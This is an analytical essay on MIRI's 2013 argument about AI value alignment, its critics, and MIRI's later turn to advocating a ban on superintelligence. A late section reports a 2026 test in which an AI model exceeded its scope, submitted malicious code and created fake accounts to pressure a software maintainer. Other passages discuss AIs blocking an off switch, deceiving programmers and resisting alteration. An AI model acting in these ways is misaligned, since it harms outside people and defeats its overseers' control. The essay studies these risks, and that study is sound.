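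Indirect normativity still depends on choosing the right procedure. The AI's builders must decide whose judgments count and how to idealize them, and two reasonable procedures could derive different values from the same person's opinions. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky believed, a small mistake in choosing the procedure could be as bad as leaving a value off a list.

### Understanding and caring

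The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought the story about pleasure centers undermined itself. He argued that an AI that could not tell pleasing people from putting them all on a dopamine drip would be just as confused about everything else, and so would never become powerful enough to be a threat.

Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with MIRI, replied on LessWrong in September 2013, four months after Yudkowsky's post. He agreed that a superintelligence would know what its makers had meant, but said it might not care. Its makers have to write its goals into an early version, the "seed", which is not yet smart enough to understand them. By the time the system understands, it is already pursuing the goals they wrote, and learning that they would be horrified gives it no reason to change. Bensinger argued that, given "the five theses", the problem was urgent if people were likely to build a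 decent artificial programmer before an excellent artificial ethicist. A slightly better programmer could keep improving itself, while a half-good AI that edited its own morals might just as easily make them worse.

This is a good answer to Loosemore because, as the orthogonality thesis implies, a system can understand a goal without having it. But Bensinger assumed that the goals come first and the understanding later. In large language models, the understanding came first. They could follow ordinary English well before they could outwit anyone, so developers can now use a model's understanding while still training it.

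Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) used this change to criticize MIRI. Barnett distinguished between specifying a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones (value identification) and getting an AI to care about maximizing that function. He argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, was on its way to solving value identification about as well as an average person could. Users could describe an outcome, ask whether it was good, and usually get a sensible answer. GPT-4 also tended to do what users meant. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI had described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room after Mickey tells it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at tasks like that.

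Barnett put a disclaimer at the top: "I'm not saying that MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values." An AI can understand values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. His point was that GPT-4 gave its judgments openly, in a form people could use. He also didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

Some of his evidence that MIRI had expected value identification to be hard is persuasive. He quoted an Arbital article saying that, as of 2017, no formal proposal for such a function had survived criticism. He also found a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky praised someone else's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger had acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict such good language ability so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI.

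Barnett also cited *Five theses, two lemmas* as an example of MIRI using the complexity of value to argue that alignment is hard. In a footnote, he calls "Large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness" the first lemma, but it is the second. The first, which he doesn't mention there, is indirect normativity. Barnett concluded that the complexity of value is mostly a reason to have an AI learn human values instead of hardcoding them. Yudkowsky had said much the same in 2013 under the first lemma.

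Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had always distinguished what an AI can predict from what it prefers, and had only ever thought the preferences were hard to get right. Barnett protested that he had never said otherwise. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a signed preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI. In his comment on the essay that year, Yudkowsky explained that its point was how much information has to get into a system's preferences. The essay left open how difficult this would be, and was consistent with people just typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

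These replies mostly rebut a claim that Barnett had disowned. Yudkowsky wrote that people who find language models hugely encouraging about alignment are mistaken, but that explaining why would take a separate post. Someone replying to him asked what observation would count against his theory, and suggested a model that matches a 99th-percentile human on long computer tasks, follows instructions as intended and lets people shut it off. Barnett wrote a year later that he stood by his argument but had worded it carelessly.

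Yudkowsky wrote the 2013 post long before the dispute, which makes it useful evidence here. It supports him on the question of understanding. Indirect normativity requires an AI that can model people well, so he can hardly have believed that no AI would ever be able to. His complexity thesis also concerns a superintelligence with the wrong final preferences, not one that makes bad predictions.

But Yudkowsky also wrote of indirect normativity and stable self-improvement that "we can't describe how to do these things using infinite computing power". With infinite computing power and enough data, prediction would be the easy part. He must have thought we lacked a way to turn predictions about people into a definition of a good outcome, a way to make that definition the AI's goal, or both. Value identification is Barnett's term for finding that definition, so Barnett was right that MIRI had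 presented it as an unsolved problem.

Whether GPT-4 came close to solving value identification depends on the standard. Barnett asked for judgments as good as an ordinary person's. In the MIRI post, Yudkowsky asked for idealized judgments, based on what people would want if they knew everything a superintelligence knew. Sensible answers to everyday moral questions are weak evidence that a model can make those. Barnett thought Yudkowsky's standard was unreasonably high, and quoted a later essay in which Yudkowsky said he was worried about AI killing literally everyone, not about perfect goals. Ordinary moral judgment is enough to recognize that outcome as bad. By the lower standard, then, language models have made value identification much easier than MIRI expected, and the remaining difficulty is getting an AI to act on the judgments it can already make.

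A security test in July 2026 provided some evidence about that difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was measuring the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release were off. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under such permissive conditions to find out what they can do. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reported, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer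 into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulations and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. These results are a problem for anyone who hopes that a model's good answers will be enough to keep its actions safe. They do not refute Barnett, who had always treated getting an AI to care as a separate problem.

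The result also doesn't show that the model knew and didn't care. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned during the task that its targets were part of the simulation, so its answers under questioning may not reflect what it believed during the attack. It attacked to get the data the testers had asked for, and nothing in the attack suggests a hidden final goal. Järviniemi and colleagues judged that the model's reasons for thinking its targets were simulated were invalid, and advised evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment anyway. Loosemore had expected an AI that misjudged something so basic to be too confused to do any damage, but Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while reasoning badly about whether its targets were real.

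## The difficulty of Friendliness and the strategy drawn from it

### A large but bounded difficulty

Yudkowsky called his second lemma the "large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness". The difficulty is extra because a careless team only has to build a self-improving AI, while a careful team also has to give its AI good goals that last. Yudkowsky did not explain "bounded", but he probably meant that the extra work is finite. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a powerful AI with humane goals is possible, so enough effort should produce one. But a finite task can still take centuries. In MIRI's October 2013 strategy conversation, he said that people could do almost anything in 200 years, including building a superintelligence that did not believe in the number 17.

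Yudkowsky gave two reasons for calling the difficulty large. The first was that getting the goals right takes a lot of work and cleverness, because human values are complex and fragile. The second, which he thought was probably more important, was that the rest of the AI has to be clean enough for its goals to survive "a billion sequential self-modifications". In the conversation, he guessed that choosing the goals would be 10% of the work and making them last the other 90%.

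Yudkowsky's explanation was that an AI's observations can correct its false beliefs but not its bad values. If a faulty change makes an AI believe that things fall upward, its predictions will fail, and the parts of it that still work can detect the error. If a change makes it value staples instead of people, it will see more staples and count that as success.

The number of modifications makes this worse. Suppose each one has a probability *p* of corrupting the goals, the errors are independent, and nothing ever repairs them. The probability that the goals are intact after *n* modifications is then

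(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

| Chance of corruption per modification | Goals intact after a thousand | After a million | After a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 99.9% | 37% | almost 0% |
| One in a billion | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 37% |
| One in a trillion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Ordinary testing could not establish error rates this low. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a trillion, a team would need about three trillion trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the real modifications.

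But this depends heavily on the assumption that errors in different modifications are independent. If one core component checks every modification, a flaw in it might ruin the goals, but a sound one would protect them every time. If the chance of such a flaw is 0.1%, the goals have a 99.9% chance of surviving, whether the AI makes a thousand modifications or a billion. Yudkowsky hoped for something like this, and wanted to prove that the AI's reasoning had no "conditionally independent probability of error" at each step.

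The error rate could also fall as the AI gets smarter. If it starts at 1% and halves with every modification, the goals have about a 98% chance of surviving any number of modifications. Yudkowsky accepted a version of this point in the MIRI post, writing that an AI smart enough to modify itself cleanly will tend to do so anyway. But he worried that an intelligence explosion might start with cruder systems, such as programs that rewrite themselves by genetic algorithms, which try variations and keep whatever works best. By the time such a system could protect its goals, they might no longer be the ones its makers chose.

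The extra difficulty depends partly on the gap between the ability an AI needs to start an intelligence explosion and the ability it needs to modify itself without changing its goals. Yudkowsky gave no estimate of that gap. It might be small, because an AI that understands itself well enough to design a better successor may also understand what keeps its goals stable. It might be large if the AI can measure a successor's ability with simple tests but has no comparable test for the successor's goals.

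The calculation also leaves people out. If they can notice a corrupted goal and reverse the change, an error need not be permanent.

### What the two implications assume

Yudkowsky concluded that researchers should start on indirect normativity and stable self-improvement as early as possible, because basic research often takes a long time. He also concluded that a Friendly AI project needs some advantage over its competitors to finish before a less careful project "hacks together" a sloppier AI.

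The case for an early start assumes that people can do useful work before they know what advanced AI will look like. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, defended this assumption with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could complete this search, but the description showed what a practical program had to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of an AI that reliably pursues its goals. Chess has fixed rules, though, whereas they had to guess which features of future AI would matter.

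They also had to explain why the work couldn't wait for ordinary AI research or for AI systems that could do it. They chose problems that few others were studying and that they thought people could not safely delegate to AI. For example, an AI with a reason to deceive its programmers would be a poor choice to design AIs that don't deceive.

The second implication needs more assumptions, mostly about competition. If a careless team needs 20 years to build an AI and making it Friendly takes another ten, a careful team that starts at the same time has to work one and a half times as fast to tie. This matters only if the first team to finish largely determines the future, and if the careless team will neither stop nor adopt the careful team's methods. Yudkowsky's post doesn't argue for these assumptions or cite *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper about AI races listed in MIRI's review of its 2013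 strategy research.

The two implications can also conflict. Open research attracts help from outside a project's own staff, but a project that publishes everything may lose the lead it needs. Muehlhauser pointed out in the October conversation that people could use knowledge about Friendly AI to build an unfriendly one.

Neither good nor bad actors knew how to build a safe AI, which is a good reason not to concentrate on stopping the "bad" ones. But it does not show that research is better than stopping everyone, an option the post does not discuss.

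### The October 2013 conversation

Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei questioned nearly every part of this strategy. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements along with the transcript. Steinhardt wrote the first draft of the summary, and Yudkowsky replaced several descriptions of his own views.

One dispute was over whether developers have to design for safety from the beginning. Steinhardt thought this was a matter of degree, and that more technical safety research would let developers add safety later. He also thought that statistical methods could be very robust, and that logical ones were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only under the conditions it covered. He imagined an AI that makes people happy while that is its only way to make them smile, but covers the universe with smiling faces once it can produce them directly.

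Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible for a capable AI. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would first make mistakes that stopped them from working. Yudkowsky replied that working is necessary for an AI to be safe, but not sufficient. In his example, the AI knows the difference between happiness and a smile, but the programmers are mistaken about its goal because they have seen only its good behavior.

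If developers could read the AI's goal, they might catch the problem. Amodei thought that the difficulty of making an AI's internals transparent was the "linchpin" of the debate, and Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, easier transparency would be the reason. Yudkowsky expected developers to find methods that worked first and try to understand them afterwards, which was a good prediction about modern AI. He was less accurate about which methods they would use. He suggested that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt told him that they were the most popular approach at the time.

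Karnofsky thought the philosophical problems were real but wanted people to tackle them later, with better AI tools. Yudkowsky answered that by then progress might be too fast to leave enough time, and that tools powerful enough to help might not be safe. Capable AI research assistants have since arrived before superintelligence, which supports Karnofsky on the timing. People still disagree about whether to trust such assistants with the hardest safety problems.

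They also disagreed about who should do the work. Karnofsky told Yudkowsky that the problem was "too big for you and your team" and needed to become a field like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would find this more attractive if he could see how everyone might learn to build a Friendly AI without someone having built an unfriendly one five years earlier. He also doubted that academics would make progress, because people who proposed ideas about Friendly AI rarely tried to break them. Amodei objected that this was circular, since the field barely existed and its importance was part of what they were debating. Yudkowsky admitted he had no good theory of why others made so little progress.

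Karnofsky then suggested another way out of the race. He said people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready for it, often with governments taking control, and he thought it was not that hard to get powerful people to take security risks seriously. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could explain Friendly AI to politicians. A decade later, MIRI based its strategy on a view much closer to Karnofsky's.

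### The workshops and the Löbian obstacle

In the meantime MIRI did the research that Yudkowsky had called for. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, it held five workshops that year, each with eight to 13 participants. They attracted 35 researchers in all, of whom 15 had PhDs and three were university faculty at assistant professor level or above. The December workshop led to seven technical reports. Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI made about as much public progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all its previous years, though he was disappointed by how little independent work followed.

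Several workshops dealt with the Löbian obstacle, which arises when an AI tries to trust a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose an AI acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. To build a smarter successor that follows the same rule, it needs the general principle that if T proves an action is safe, then the action is safe. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one because it doesn't yet know what they will be.

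Löb's theorem rules this out. For any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. If T proved that implication for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The AI can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system than T, but that successor can trust only one with a still weaker system, so this approach would not work for a billion self-modifications.

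Mathematicians have found ways around the problem. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver, who visited one of the workshops, proposed that the second agent might only think while the first one acts. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the same problem, and presents two alternatives that avoid it.

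*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the more basic objection that an agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because the agent has to assume some arbitrary prior probabilities about its environment. Yudkowsky had already conceded much of this in October 2013. He wanted proofs about how the AI reasons, and expected its reasoning about the outside world to be probabilistic. Such proofs might keep the AI's goals stable, but they would not show that its actions will turn out well.

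Yudkowsky did not think the Löbian obstacle was a major barrier to AI. He said it might have a simple solution or never come up in a real system. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to start working on self-modification. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times and still took him to mean that it was a small obstacle MIRI expected to overcome.

They also discussed how to build a self-modifying agent that lets people switch it off, a problem that is easier to connect with real AI. Steinhardt suggested an agent that maximizes its utility but always shuts down when a light goes on. Yudkowsky replied that if the agent saw someone reaching for the switch, it would put its hand in the way. The light would then stay off, so the agent would not have broken any rule.

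MIRI (2014) also published notes of a January conversation between Steinhardt and Muehlhauser. Steinhardt said he would motivate AI safety by pointing to poorly engineered systems and people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper framed that way, but some people were not excited about it. In his review of 2013, he wrote that top researchers' most common complaint about MIRI's work was that it was not formal or clear enough.

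### Soares's four claims

In 2015 Soares restated the basic argument in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* and named Yudkowsky's five theses as a related post. His claims were that people have a general ability to solve problems, that AI could become much more intelligent than people, that highly intelligent AI would shape the future, and that such AI would not be beneficial by default.

Soares kept the idea behind orthogonality with the example of an AI programmed to cure cancer, which would change its goal only if it predicted that doing so would lead to a cure. He also kept convergent instrumental goals, saying that this AI might kidnap people for experiments and resist attempts to alter it. But he did not claim that an AI would improve itself very quickly, and he left out the complexity and fragility of value. His argument requires only that good goals do not come automatically with intelligence,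 so a reader can accept it without deciding how complex human values are or how much harm a small error in specifying them would do.

Yudkowsky's second implication needs the claim that highly intelligent AI would shape the future, but his post omits it. That claim depends on whether an AI could gain a decisive technological or strategic advantage over humanity. Soares called this the most uncertain of his claims, although he still expected the answer to be a clear "yes".

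### From research to a ban

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI made policy and communications higher priorities than research. Its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It no longer expected anyone to find a technical solution in time. Soares had written in December 2020 that the research program MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". Meanwhile, the public and policymakers had responded to warnings about extinction better than MIRI expected. Senator Chuck Schumer, for example, opened a 2023 US Senate forum by asking participants for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

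In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI went further and called for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. The first step would be an "off switch". Governments would track the relevant hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could shut it down. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response. MIRI also rejected the idea that it is enough for the "right" people to build superintelligence before the "wrong" people do.

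MIRI still holds Yudkowsky's main premise of 2013, that even well-meaning developers don't know how to build a safe AI, but its estimate of the extra difficulty has grown. A lead of a few years helps a careful project if Friendliness takes a few extra years. In *The Problem*, MIRI wrote that the research could easily take several generations, and no project can hope for a lead that long. The only way to get enough time is then to stop every project, including the careful ones. The 2013 strategy was to start the research as early as possible, but according to a footnote in the 2024 update, Yudkowsky and Soares even thought that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence and should first work on enhancing human minds.

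MIRI also doubted that a well-funded crash program would help. It thought too few experts could recognize a solution that wouldn't kill everyone, and that an organizer would struggle to tell them apart from people with strong incentives to oversell their ideas. Amodei's complaint about circularity applies here too, because deciding who counts as an expert depends partly on accepting MIRI's view of the problem.

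Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, was among the critics. She wrote in the 2024 update that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted technical arguments aimed at regulators, government advisers and decision makers at AI labs, and did not expect much regulatory success within one to three years. One reader asked how confident MIRI was that a foundational research organization could influence policy. Another thought the kind of mind enhancement Yudkowsky and Soares hoped for was many decades away.

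A ban also has to be enforceable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for MIRI. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher compared such a treaty to past arms control agreements, but acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work. It is also uncertain whether rival powers would sign. MIRI maintains a memo, last updated in October 2026, of Chinese statements in favor of cooperating on AI governance. These are evidence that China is willing to talk, which is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to inspections. MIRI has kept to this course, and its *Announcing* (2026) mentions six new papers by its governance researchers.

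Yudkowsky wrote in the 2013 post that giant supercomputers "may be less important" to a Friendly AI project than bringing together the smartest researchers. In 2026 the leading AI companies compete for researchers too, but they train their models in enormous data centers, and a brilliant team with little hardware could not stay ahead of them. Some people at MIRI concluded from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that a world-destroying AI might need few or no further algorithmic advances. The MIRI Technical Governance Team centered the draft agreement on limiting the scale of AI training, which would accomplish little if computing power were a minor factor.

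Yudkowsky hedged the remark, and it was about building a *Friendly* AI, which nobody has done. Developers can have more computing power without knowing which goals to give an AI or how to keep them stable. The draft agreement restricts some research as well as hardware, presumably because better algorithms would let developers do more with the computing power they were still allowed. The contrast between researchers and supercomputers is also less sharp now that AI systems write code and run experiments, so a company can turn some of its computing power into research labor.
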